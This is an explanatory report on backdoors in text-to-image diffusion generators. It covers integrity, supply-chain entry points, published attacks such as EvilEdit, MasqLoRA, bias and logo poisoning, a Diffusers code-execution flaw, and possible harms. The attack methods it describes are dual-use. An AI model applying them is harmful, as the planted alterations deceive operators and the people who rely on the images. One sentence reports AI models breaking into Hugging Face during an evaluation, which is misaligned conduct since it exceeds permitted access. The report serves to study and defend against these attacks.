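# Backdoors in deployed image generators: the integrity of generated images and the grounds for trusting the model

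## What does integrity mean for an image generator?

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces pictures from a written description, called the prompt. Designers, publishers, teachers and advertisers use these generators. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys a generator and answers for its output, and has often downloaded the model from someone else. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the model. The generator works normally until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it produces whatever the attacker chose, called the target.

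Security specialists treat this kind of harm as a loss of integrity. The term has a settled meaning for bank records and operating systems, but it must be adapted for a picture that did not exist until somebody asked for it. Whether an operator can find a backdoor, remove it and then vouch for the model depends on exactly what the backdoor damaged.

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, a widely used design for image generators, and particularly the Stable Diffusion family of models. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's trained weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

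### How a diffusion model makes an image

Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that ruins images. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats to these models and defences against them, set out the two halves. The forward half takes a real image and adds a little Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) at each of $T$ steps, until practically nothing but noise remains:

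$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise, and the small number $\beta_t$ sets how much noise the step adds. The reverse half uses a neural network trained on noisy images to estimate the noise in them. Removing part of the estimated noise leaves a slightly cleaner image.

Latent diffusion models, the type to which Stable Diffusion belongs, do this work on a compressed version of the image, the latent. From prompt to picture the process runs as follows:

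1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word.
2. The software draws the starting noise at random. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.
3. The network estimates the noise in the latent, the software removes some of it, and the two repeat this many times. At every pass the encoded prompt steers the estimate through cross-attention.
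4. A decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

Cross-attention is the part that links each word of the prompt to regions of the image. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position in the half-finished image supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each word supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how much that word matters at that position. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values. In a prompt about a dog on a beach, "dog" gets high weights mainly where the dog is forming.

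The training objective is simple. Given a noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and an encoded caption $c$, the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to match the noise $\epsilon$ that went in:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

The generator learns which pictures go with which words entirely from its training data. It stores these associations as numbers in its weights, and has no separate list of rules that an operator could consult. A malicious link between a phrase and a picture is stored the same way as any other.

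### Backdoor, trigger and target

Suppose a publisher runs a generator for its illustrators, and an attacker has altered the model so that every prompt containing the phrase "harvest festival" yields an image with a small printed slogan in the lower corner. An illustrator who types "a village square at noon" gets a village square, but typing "a village square during the harvest festival" produces a competent picture of the festival with the slogan added. The phrase is the trigger, and the picture with the slogan is the target. The backdoor is the hidden behaviour that makes the model produce the target when the trigger appears in a prompt.

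*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for diffusion models, lists five types of target. The generator may add a patch that fills a corner or spreads faintly over the whole picture, replace one object with another (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog), add an object, impose a style, or return one fixed image. Triggers also vary. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, two early attacks on diffusion models that take no prompt, placed the trigger in the starting noise.

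The range of targets differs from that in older work on classifiers, the models that sort inputs into categories. A backdoored classifier returns a wrong label from a fixed list, and anyone who knows the right label can see the mistake. But thousands of different pictures would satisfy an image prompt such as "a village square at noon", so the illustrator has no single correct image to compare with the generator's output.

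Two conditions make the example precise. Write $M$ for the original generator and $\hat{M}$ for the altered one, $y$ for a clean prompt, $y^{+}$ for the same prompt with the trigger in it, and $z$ for the starting noise. First, a triggered prompt yields the target with probability near 1:

$$\Pr\big[\hat{M}(y^{+}, z) \in \mathcal{T}(y)\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Second, on clean prompts the altered generator's output stays, on average, within a small distance of the original's:

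$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\hat{M}(y, z),\, M(y, z)\big)\big] \le \eta$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(y)$ is the set of images that count as the target for prompt $y$ (in the example, festival scenes with the slogan on them), $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are small numbers. Lin and colleagues call the same two conditions specificity and utility, and express them as squared differences between images, which the attacker tries to make small. The first condition is easier to test as written here, because a tester can estimate the probability from the share of triggered prompts that produce the target. Most experiments report this share as the attack success rate.

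Both conditions are matters of degree. A backdoor that fires on half of the triggered prompts is still a backdoor, but a less reliable one. The choice of $d$ also matters. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers about 0.15 per cent of a 512 by 512 image, so a generator that stamps one on every picture could count as nearly identical to the original under a crude pixel-by-pixel distance. The second condition refers to $M$, which an operator who downloaded the altered file may never have had.

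In practice, the trigger must also be rare in normal operation, a requirement missing from the formulas. Otherwise users would grow suspicious, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call a malicious modification of this kind a "trojan" and the trigger a "backdoor pattern". Both terms also appear in the wider literature.

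### Integrity beside confidentiality and availability

Information security traditionally has three aims. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, Congress defined confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, availability as timely and reliable access, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. For an image generator, confidentiality protects information such as users' prompts and any private photographs in the training data. Availability means the service returns pictures when people ask for them.

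Integrity is harder to apply to an image generator. Under one definition in the NIST glossary, data has integrity when it has changed only in a specified and authorised manner. That works for a stored file, which can be compared with an earlier version, but a newly generated image has no earlier version. The slogan in the festival scene did not overwrite anything, because the scene was generated with the slogan already in it.

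NIST's definition of *system integrity* fits better because it concerns the generator rather than the picture. A system has integrity in this sense when it performs its intended function unimpaired and "free from unauthorized manipulation". By extension, a generated image has integrity when it results from the user's request and the model's intended behaviour, with no unauthorised alteration.

A change to a generator violates integrity only if it is unauthorised, meaning that it was made by somebody without the right to decide how the generator behaves. Suppose the publisher itself had set up its generator to print the company's name in the corner of every picture. The illustrators might dislike the mark, but the images would keep their integrity, because the publisher chose the mark and answers for it. If an attacker made the generator add an identical patch, that would be a violation. So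 nobody can tell from the picture alone whether its integrity has been violated.

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation against generative AI as an attack that makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. The festival backdoor meets both parts of this definition, because the generator does something its operator never intended and produces the slogan the attacker wanted. Vassilev and colleagues add that such violations let attackers exploit the trust that users and businesses place in these systems.

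In backdoor poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by interfering with training. Their index lists it under both integrity violations and privacy compromises, because an attacker can use a backdoor for more than one purpose. With image generators, integrity violations most concern the people who rely on the pictures.

### Truth, quality and proof of origin

An image can have integrity in this sense even if everything in it is invented. If someone asks for a photorealistic picture of a flooded town that does not exist and the generator produces one, the picture has full integrity. Accurate images can also lack integrity. For example, a backdoor might make a generator add a real brand of tractor, accurately drawn, to every farming scene because an intruder wanted it there.

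Not all researchers separate integrity from truthfulness this way. Wei and colleagues define truthfulness as whether an output corresponds to established facts, specific instructions and verifiable reality. Following instructions overlaps with integrity, since both concern whether users get what they asked for. But an integrity failure comes from tampering, whereas a generator that nobody has tampered with can still fail to follow an instruction, for example by drawing four apples when the prompt said five.

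Image quality is separate from integrity for a similar reason. A hand with six fingers is a flaw, but an untouched generator sometimes produces one. The second condition for a backdoor also practically guarantees that quality on clean prompts stays high, because an attacker who spoiled the ordinary output would expose the backdoor.

Congress's legal definition of integrity includes authenticity and nonrepudiation (assurance that a source cannot later deny having produced something). For generated images, it is useful to separate proof of origin from integrity. Content credentials, the signed metadata that states where an image came from and how it was edited, can correctly record that a certain generator made the festival picture on a certain day, even if the picture contains the slogan.

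### Who acts, and who is deceived

Backdoors are easy to confuse with other reasons a generator produces an unwelcome picture. The cases differ in who acted and who holds a false belief as a result.

| Case | Who acts | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | An attacker who altered the model beforehand | The user and the operator, and through them anyone who relies on the image |
| Deliberate misuse | The user, who asks for a misleading picture and gets it | The people who see the picture later |
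| Jailbreak | The user, who words a request so as to get past the operator's restrictions | The operator, who believed that the restrictions would hold |
| Ordinary error | Nobody | Nobody on purpose, though the user may be misled |

Vassilev and colleagues draw the same boundaries in different terms. They class jailbreaks among the attacks in which the attacker is the system's primary user, and they treat "misuse enablement", the deliberate circumvention of an owner's technical restrictions, as a separate goal from violating integrity. They do not cover failures that come from flawed design, such as plain inaccuracy. A jailbroken image also departs from the model's intended behaviour, but it does so because a restriction on the model's use failed. The user still received what he asked for, from a model that nobody had altered.

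Some cases fit more than one category in the table. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, and Lin and colleagues list bypassing safety filters among the threats from backdoors in diffusion models. The person typing the trigger then knows what it does, and only the operator is unaware. The attack is built as a backdoor, but its purpose is misuse. It counts as a loss of integrity because someone without authority changed how the model behaves, though it harms different people from those in the festival example.

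Errors and backdoors can look alike. A generator trained on stock photographs may reproduce a smudged watermark without any attacker being involved. An illustrator who found such a smudge in one picture could not tell whether it came from an error or a backdoor. To identify a backdoor, the illustrator would need evidence that the mark reliably appears with some feature of the prompt, and a reason to think that someone created that connection. NIST's definition of system integrity covers accidental as well as intentional manipulation, so a careless engineer who corrupted a file could also compromise a generator's integrity without introducing a backdoor.

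### Integrity and trustworthiness

A generator is trustworthy when there is evidence that it deserves reliance for a stated use. Being trusted is not enough, since people trust many things that do not deserve it. The use must be stated because a generator may deserve reliance for mood boards but none for medical teaching slides. Evidence is needed because without it an operator has no grounds for relying on a generator, even one that happens to be sound. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested text-to-image models, language models and vision-language models. Most did fairly well, but the researchers warned that a high score does not make a model trustworthy in every context.

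Integrity is necessary because the other evidence about a generator is unreliable without it. An operator who wants to know whether a generator is reliable, safe or fair tries it on a range of prompts and looks at the results. If the model contains a backdoor, the second condition means that those results will closely match what the original model would have produced. Even excellent results therefore give the operator no information about triggered prompts, for which the attacker chose the output in advance.

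A dormant backdoor may not matter if its trigger never comes up. If an operator runs the generator only on a fixed list of forty prompts and has checked every image it will publish, those images may well keep their integrity even though the model is compromised. Strictly, the operator needs only the images to have integrity in the stated use. But most deployed generators accept whatever their users type, so their operators have no fixed list of prompts to check.

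Integrity is also far from sufficient. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The list comes from the risk management framework that the agency is now revising. Freedom from backdoors belongs mainly under security. Huang and colleagues use a shorter list: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. Freedom from tampering would not by itself satisfy any of these. A generator that no one has tampered with can still draw a pressure valve the wrong way round, depict every nurse as a woman, or reproduce a recognisable face from its training photographs. Its operator may also have no procedure for handling complaints about these problems.

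The characteristics also conflict with one another, so NIST asks developers to balance them according to how a system will be used. Huang and colleagues found one such conflict in their tests, where some safety measures were so exaggerated that they made the models less useful.

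## How does a backdoor get into a generator that people use?

The publisher in the festival example probably did not build its own generator. Few users can afford to train a text-to-image model from scratch, because training needs huge datasets and immense computing power (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*). Most download a model that somebody else has released or pay an outside company to train one. Several strangers may therefore have handled the model before an illustrator uses it.

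Usually, a developer collects captioned pictures from the web and trains a base model on them. The developer then publishes the weights in a file called a checkpoint, along with a text encoder that often comes from another organisation. Someone may fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a smaller set of pictures. Users add adapters, small files of extra weights that teach the model a style or a subject. Loading software assembles these parts in memory. The operator runs the generator on its own machines or pays for a hosted service, where another company runs the model and sends back pictures.

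An attacker could get in at any of these steps:

| Point of entry | Who could tamper | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped training data | Anyone who publishes pictures and captions that the developer later collects | A finished model, with no practical way to review the pictures behind it |
| Base checkpoint | The developer's staff, or a stranger who uploads an altered copy | A model that draws well, perhaps under a name one character away from the real one |
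| Text encoder | Whoever supplies the encoder or uploads a copy of it | An ordinary component beside an untouched image network |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor or cloud company that runs the training, or the supplier of the pictures | The new style or subject that the operator asked for |
| Shared adapter | The adapter's creator | A style that works as advertised, often with many downloads |
| Loading software | Anyone who uploads a model that exploits a flaw in the software | A model that loads and runs normally |
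| Hosted service | The provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems | Finished images only |

### Poisoned pictures on the web

Poisoning means slipping altered examples into a model's training data. If the developer scrapes the web, an attacker can do this without access to the developer's computers. But the attacker has little control over the result, because the developer decides which pictures to keep and how to train on them.

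The best-known attacks on image generators assume an attacker who can do more than post pictures online. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, found that poisoning 5 per cent of the training examples could be enough to plant a backdoor. But their attacker also changed part of the training calculation, so the figure does not show what someone could achieve by posting pictures alone.

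Researchers have tested data poisoning more directly in language models. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The number stayed roughly constant as the training data grew, which suggests that a very large dataset offers less protection than its size implies. The figure of 250 may not hold for image generators, which learn from captioned pictures under a different training objective. But the result makes it harder to rule out scraped data as a point of entry just because an attacker could supply only a tiny share of it.

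### Checkpoints and text encoders

The first attacks on diffusion models appeared in late 2022. In Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), *Rickrolling the Artist*, the attacker altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. One trigger was a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter but has a different character code. When it appeared in a prompt, the altered encoder produced the vectors for a different description, so a request for boats on a lake gave a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Each backdoor took less than two minutes to install.

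The rest of the generator correctly drew what the vectors described, so an operator who inspected only the image network would find nothing wrong. Struppek and colleagues add that people who build on a text encoder usually leave it unchanged, so later training is unlikely to weaken the backdoor.

Chou and colleagues posted their attack, BadDiffusion, a few weeks later. It made a small model that took no prompt and was trained on celebrity faces produce a picture of a cat when an image of eyeglasses was added to the starting noise. This kind of trigger is harder to deliver to a text-to-image service because the operator's software normally generates the noise, but it could matter if users can upload a picture as the starting point.

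BadDiffusion's lasting contribution is its account of the victim as a careful user who downloads a checkpoint, measures the quality of its images and accepts it only if the scores match the publisher's claims. Chou and two colleagues built their altered models to pass that check. Pin-Yu Chen, one of the three, told VentureBeat in 2023 that users would be unable to spot a backdoor by inspecting image quality.

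In 2023, Zhai and colleagues applied the attack to the image network of Stable Diffusion, with triggers in the prompt. Their method, BadT2I, could add a patch to the picture, swap one object for another or impose a style. To keep the altered model behaving normally on clean prompts, they penalised differences from a frozen clean copy during training. They also mention that a model's owner can use the technique legitimately, by planting a secret trigger as a watermark to prove later that a copy belongs to them. An operator who discovers a hidden trigger therefore still has to find out who put it there and why.

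*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) inserted a backdoor without any training. The model calculates each word's key and value for cross-attention by multiplying the word's vector by matrices of learned weights. *EvilEdit* changed these matrices directly, so that a trigger phrase gave nearly the same keys and values as the target phrase. In one example on Stable Diffusion, a prompt for a stop sign produced a speed limit sign. The edit took about a second on one consumer graphics card, changed 2.2 per cent of the parameters and succeeded on up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts.

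The backdoor also largely survived further training. Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 90 per cent after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning all the model's weights. A publisher who fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint on the house style can't assume that this will remove a backdoor.

All of these results come from small research models or older versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators often have several text encoders, and the clean ones might counteract an altered one. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3, which has three. The number of encoders an attacker had to alter depended on the kind of change intended, but it was often fewer than three. The attacker could succeed by training add-on weights amounting to less than 0.2 per cent of the encoders' parameters. Having several encoders also means that an operator has more components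 to obtain from somebody else.

### How the trigger reaches a prompt

A backdoor triggered by a Cyrillic "o" works only if the character appears in a prompt, and an illustrator with an English keyboard won't type one by accident. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a malicious prompt-improvement tool that swaps in the character unnoticed. Chen and colleagues point out that users also copy prompts from untrusted sources, and that rewriting tools can leave odd strings in the final text. In these cases, the operator may have obtained the backdoored model from one place and the tool or prompt that supplies the trigger from another.

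The alternative is a trigger phrase that people already type. Wang and colleagues used "beautiful cat" as one of their triggers. The attacker does not need to get such a phrase into anyone's prompt, but users have more chances to notice that something is wrong because the phrase comes up in ordinary use. An attacker who wants to target a single organisation's pictures might choose words that this organisation uses often and others rarely, such as the name of its product.

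### Fine-tuning and shared adapters

Personalisation methods let an operator teach a model to draw a particular mascot or imitate a house style from a handful of pictures. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can use these methods to bind a trigger to a target with only a few examples. A contractor hired to add the mascot could therefore also add a backdoor, and the model would still draw the mascot as ordered.

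Tampering at this stage can cost very little. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had backdoored a downloadable language model with ten poisoned training examples, in about an hour and for under $100. Her model wrote insecure code, so her figures don't transfer directly to image generators.

Most people who customise a generator never fine-tune anything. They download an adapter, usually of a kind called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A LoRA leaves the original matrix of weights $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

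$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is typically between 4 and 16. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter stores 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2 per cent. Adapters are therefore small files, and people share them freely on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, the two main ones for image models. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a popular adapter on Civitai can reach hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads, and that the main sharing sites generally have no dedicated check for backdoors in adapters.

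Lyu and colleagues built an adapter attack called MasqLoRA and compared it with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The altered generator was supposed to draw a car when asked for "a photo of a car", but a cat, a dog or a plane when asked for "a photo of a cool car". They tested each target separately and averaged the results. The CLIP score in the last column measures how well images match clean prompts, and higher scores are better.

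| Attack | What the attacker changes | Attack success rate | CLIP score on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | The image network, by further training | 75.2% | 28.45 |
| Personalisation | The base model, from a few examples | 82.5% | 27.43 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights, by direct editing | 98.3% | 28.31 |
| Adapter simply trained on poisoned data | The adapter only | 5.4% | 32.26 |
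| MasqLoRA | The adapter only | 99.8% | 31.42 |

Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 33.12 on the CLIP measure, and a harmless adapter scored 32.36. The three older attacks lowered the model's score on ordinary prompts by four to six points, while MasqLoRA came within one point of the harmless adapter. Someone who could compare the model with a clean copy would be more likely to notice the older attacks.

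To judge success, Lyu and colleagues generated 5,000 triggered images for each of three targets and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to classify which images showed the target. The automatic judge is probably not a serious weakness, because a cat is easy to tell from a car. A bigger problem is that every triggered image came from the same prompt, so the 15,000 images differed only in their starting noise and target. The rates measure each attack's reliability only on that prompt, and an attack could do worse when the trigger is part of a long description.

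Lyu and colleagues also reran the competing attacks from the published code, on a task they designed for their own method, so I would not read much into the gap between 98.3 and 99.8 per cent.

 The much larger gap between 5.4 and 99.8 per cent matters more.

The 5.4 per cent came from an adapter trained on a mixture of honest and poisoned pictures. "Car" and "cool car" have nearly the same meaning to the text encoder, and an adapter has few parameters to distinguish them, so the honest and poisoned examples conflicted during training. MasqLoRA avoided the conflict by also changing how the encoder represents the trigger phrase. The newer Stable Diffusion XL gave almost the same results, with 4.9 per cent for the plain poisoned adapter and 99.6 per cent for MasqLoRA. On this evidence, a few bad pictures in an adapter's training set are unlikely to create a dependable backdoor on an everyday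 phrase by accident, and an attacker has to make one deliberately.

A backdoor can survive when users load several adapters at once, as they often do. With four MasqLoRA adapters loaded together on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack's success rate fell only to 91.6 per cent. Backdoors hidden in adapters for artistic styles were weaker, and their success rate fell from 81.4 to 65.5 per cent. Combining that many adapters also reduced image quality on clean prompts, so a user might blame the combination for any odd picture.

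### Loading software

A model repository can hold program code as well as weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's free library for loading and running diffusion models, is supposed to run such code only if the user approves it. In *FaceHugger*, published on 27 July 2026, Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, described flaws that let any code in a malicious repository run without approval on the machine that loaded the repository. The library checked for unapproved code before loading any, but the code it loaded could differ from what the check had found. The advisory *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), in OSV, a public database of software flaws, confirms that code could run even when the user had explicitly refused permission.

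Diffusers has about 7 million downloads a month. Many of these are probably automated systems reinstalling the library, so the number of people affected is unknown. Zafran reported the first two flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March. Zaban and Shani say the corrected version, 0.38.0, came out on 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. Either way, the fix was available almost three months before the full account appeared. Operators still running an older version remain exposed.

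Running malicious code when a model loads is a different attack from planting a backdoor in its weights. A backdoor in the weights can only influence what the model draws. Malicious code can use the loading program's permissions to read a password or contact an outside server, and it runs whether or not anyone types a trigger.

But code with that much access could also alter pictures. It could overwrite the checkpoint on disk, substitute another text encoder, insert words into prompts or stamp a slogan on finished images. If it changed only the prompts or the finished images, the weights would stay clean, and anyone inspecting them would find nothing even though the publisher's festival pictures carried the slogan. Updating diffusers prevents the break-in, but it does not reverse changes an intruder has already made or protect against a backdoor in the weights, which loads as ordinary data.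 Signatures and component lists address the separate problem of whether the operator received the files it meant to get.

### Hosted services

An operator that rents a generator leaves most of these decisions to the provider, which chooses the checkpoint, the encoders and the loading software, and may rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. A dishonest employee or an intruder could tamper with any of these. The operator can't inspect the weights and may not learn that the provider has replaced the model. It can still send test prompts and check the images, but the results apply only to the model that produced those images.

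A large provider may well have better security than a publisher with one technician. But the operator has to trust that it does, and has less evidence to examine if a suspicious picture appears.

### Known cases

No one has publicly documented a backdoor in the weights of an image generator that people were using. Researchers demonstrated all the attacks described above on models they controlled.

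The closest recorded incidents involve other kinds of model or other kinds of attack. In 2025 Zeng and colleagues identified a text model shared on Hugging Face that very probably contained a backdoor. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a Hugging Face repository whose files were named like LoRA weights. Loading them ran commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it. It is unclear from the file names whether the supposed adapter was for images. The code was meant to collect information, and there is no sign that it altered images.

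Intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached several internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the break-in to its own models during an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, according to Zaban and Shani. If the intruders had altered a popular checkpoint at its source, operators could have downloaded a backdoor even though the address and name were correct.

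The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. A backdoor isn't visible in ordinary use, and few people who download an adapter check it for one. Attackers also have much of what they need, since the code for BadDiffusion, Rickrolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit is public. However, attackers who want money have easier options. Stealing passwords through a malicious file pays sooner than adding a slogan to generated pictures of a festival.

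## What harm can a backdoored generator do where images are relied on?

A slogan in a festival picture would do little more than embarrass the publisher, but researchers who work on defences usually worry about more serious harm. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) names forensic image analysis and AI-assisted journalism as uses where a backdoor could have severe ethical and legal consequences. In *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025), the same group worries about digital art, design and media production, where an unwanted trademark could bring lawsuits and damage reputations. The group also mentions healthcare imaging as an application of diffusion models.

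Neither paper tests any of these harms. Their experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with backdoors that added a patch to the corner or turned the picture black and white, on prompts such as a castle on a hill. The group may still be right about the harms, but before a backdoor hurts anyone, somebody has to type the trigger, the generator has to produce the target, a reviewer has to let the picture through, and somebody else has to rely on it. Most experiments stop once the generator has produced the target.

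| Use | How a trigger could lead to harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | An illustration carries a political or emotional slant, and readers absorb it | Slanted pictures demonstrated; effect on readers asserted |
| Advertising and design | A routine phrase adds a company's logo, and the agency publishes it | Logos demonstrated; publication and legal trouble plausible |
| Forensic image work | An investigator relies on a picture with a changed detail | Asserted |
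| Medical imaging | A generated scan with a false sign of disease enters teaching or training material | Asserted for teaching; plausible for training |
| Training other models | A new model learns the alteration from generated pictures | Demonstrated for logos passing to a second generator; plausible for a subtle bias passing to a classifier |

### Planted bias

The most detailed study of subtle targets, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024), used pairs of ordinary words as triggers, such as "doctor" and "reading". The target was a feature the prompt left open, such as the doctor's skin colour, so the picture still showed everything the user had asked for.

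For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion on 400 pictures with the planted feature. They added 400 ordinary pictures for each of the two words alone, so that the model would learn to add the feature only when both words appeared. They then wrote 300 varied prompts containing both words and generated 20 pictures from each. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to check each picture for the feature. Its results matched human judgements on 97.6 per cent of pictures for skin colour and 90.4 per cent for a top hat.

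An untouched generator sometimes draws the same features by chance, so the researchers gave a clean model the same prompts:

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Model | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald president in a red tie | Stable Diffusion XL | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | Stable Diffusion XL | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | Stable Diffusion XL | 8.6% | 68.5% |
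| president, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% |

Naseh and colleagues summarise this as a four- to eightfold increase, which is accurate for four of the six rows. The exceptions are the yellow wall, which became 3.7 times as common, and old people, who became only 1.6 times as common because the clean model already drew them in 44 per cent of pictures. In all six cases, the score for how well the pictures matched their prompts changed by at most 0.1.

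The attack succeeded more often with a single repeated prompt than with varied prompts. "A photo of a doctor reading a book" gave a dark-skinned doctor in all 1,000 pictures, against 80.8 per cent across the varied prompts. For Einstein's top hat, the rate was 74.3 per cent with a single prompt and 47.4 per cent with varied prompts. Success rates from a single prompt, like those for the adapter attack MasqLoRA, may therefore overstate how well an attack works.

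The backdoor also affected prompts that lacked the full trigger. For example, prompts with "professor" but not "cinematic" produced a woman in 59.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 14.7 per cent for the clean model. This spreads the bias to more pictures, but also gives users more chances to notice it.

*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (final version, USENIX Security 2025) says that an attacker could choose common word sequences that innocent users would type by accident. The researchers' own search for test prompts gives some reason to doubt this. In two large collections of real user prompts, they found so few containing both words of a trigger pair that they had GPT-4 write the test prompts instead. An ordinary customer of a general image service would probably set off one of these backdoors very rarely, but a medical publisher would ask for pictures of doctors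 reading far more often.

### Planted logos

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made generators add a company's logo to objects such as backpacks without being asked to. Their basic attack has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, but it violates the integrity of the pictures in the same way. They used software to blend a logo into existing pictures, left the captions unchanged, and fine-tuned generators on the result. They did this with two datasets, one of 3,000 varied pictures made with the Midjourney generator and one of 78 tarot cards for teaching a model an artistic style.

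They then generated 100 pictures from prompts that did not mention a logo, and used detection software to look for the logo in them. When the researchers had altered all of the varied training pictures, the logo appeared in 45.0 per cent of the images from Stable Diffusion XL, 27.6 per cent from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 23.9 per cent from FLUX, a newer model. These are averages over eight invented logos. When they altered only a quarter of the training pictures, the rate on Stable Diffusion XL fell to 10.5 per cent.

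People compared the detector's finds with the real logo and confirmed 85 per cent of them. The true rate on Stable Diffusion XL could therefore be closer to 38 per cent than 45, unless the detector also missed some logos.

An attacker who publishes a dataset for others to download can realistically alter every picture in it, but one who hopes that a developer will scrape a few pictures from the web cannot. With a trigger, the attacker can alter far fewer pictures. When the altered pictures had "4K, high quality" in their captions, altering 5 per cent of the dataset put the logo in 45.5 per cent of images from prompts with that phrase. With "backpack" as the trigger, the figure was 48.5 per cent.

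Many people habitually add "4K, high quality" to their prompts to get a sharper picture. When that phrase is the trigger, the sceptics' objection that an attacker has to get the trigger into somebody's prompt is weak, though it still holds for triggers made of invisible characters or rare pairs of words.

### Why a plausible picture gets past a reviewer

People usually look at generated pictures before they publish them, which is a good defence against backdoors that produce obviously wrong images. If an illustrator asks for a car and gets a cat, she throws the picture away. But if she asks for a president writing a letter and the backdoor makes him bald and gives him a red tie, she has no reason to reject the picture, because it still fits her request.

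The evidence of tampering is how often the feature appears. Suppose the illustrator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her generator has the bald-president backdoor. The feature is about 5.4 times as likely from the backdoored model as from the clean one (64.6 divided by 12.0), so one such picture should raise her estimate only to about 1 in 190. Five in a row, from different prompts, would raise it to roughly 80 per cent. This calculation assumes that she knows which feature to watch for and how often a clean model produces it, but in practice she knows neither. The five pictures may also go to five different colleagues, in which case nobody sees the repetition.

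Jang and colleagues asked reviewers to imagine that they were choosing training pictures, warned them that some pictures might have been tampered with, and showed them 25 altered and 25 original pictures one at a time. The reviewers flagged few of the altered pictures, although they easily spotted logos that the researchers had simply pasted on. GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures only slightly more often than the reviewers did, and about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. It did better when the researchers showed it several pictures together, because the same mark then appeared repeatedly.

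This test used training pictures rather than finished work, and an art director would probably recognise a competitor's real logo faster than an unfamiliar symbol. But the reviewers had been warned and were looking for signs of editing, while an illustrator on a deadline usually has no warning and is checking whether the picture suits the article.

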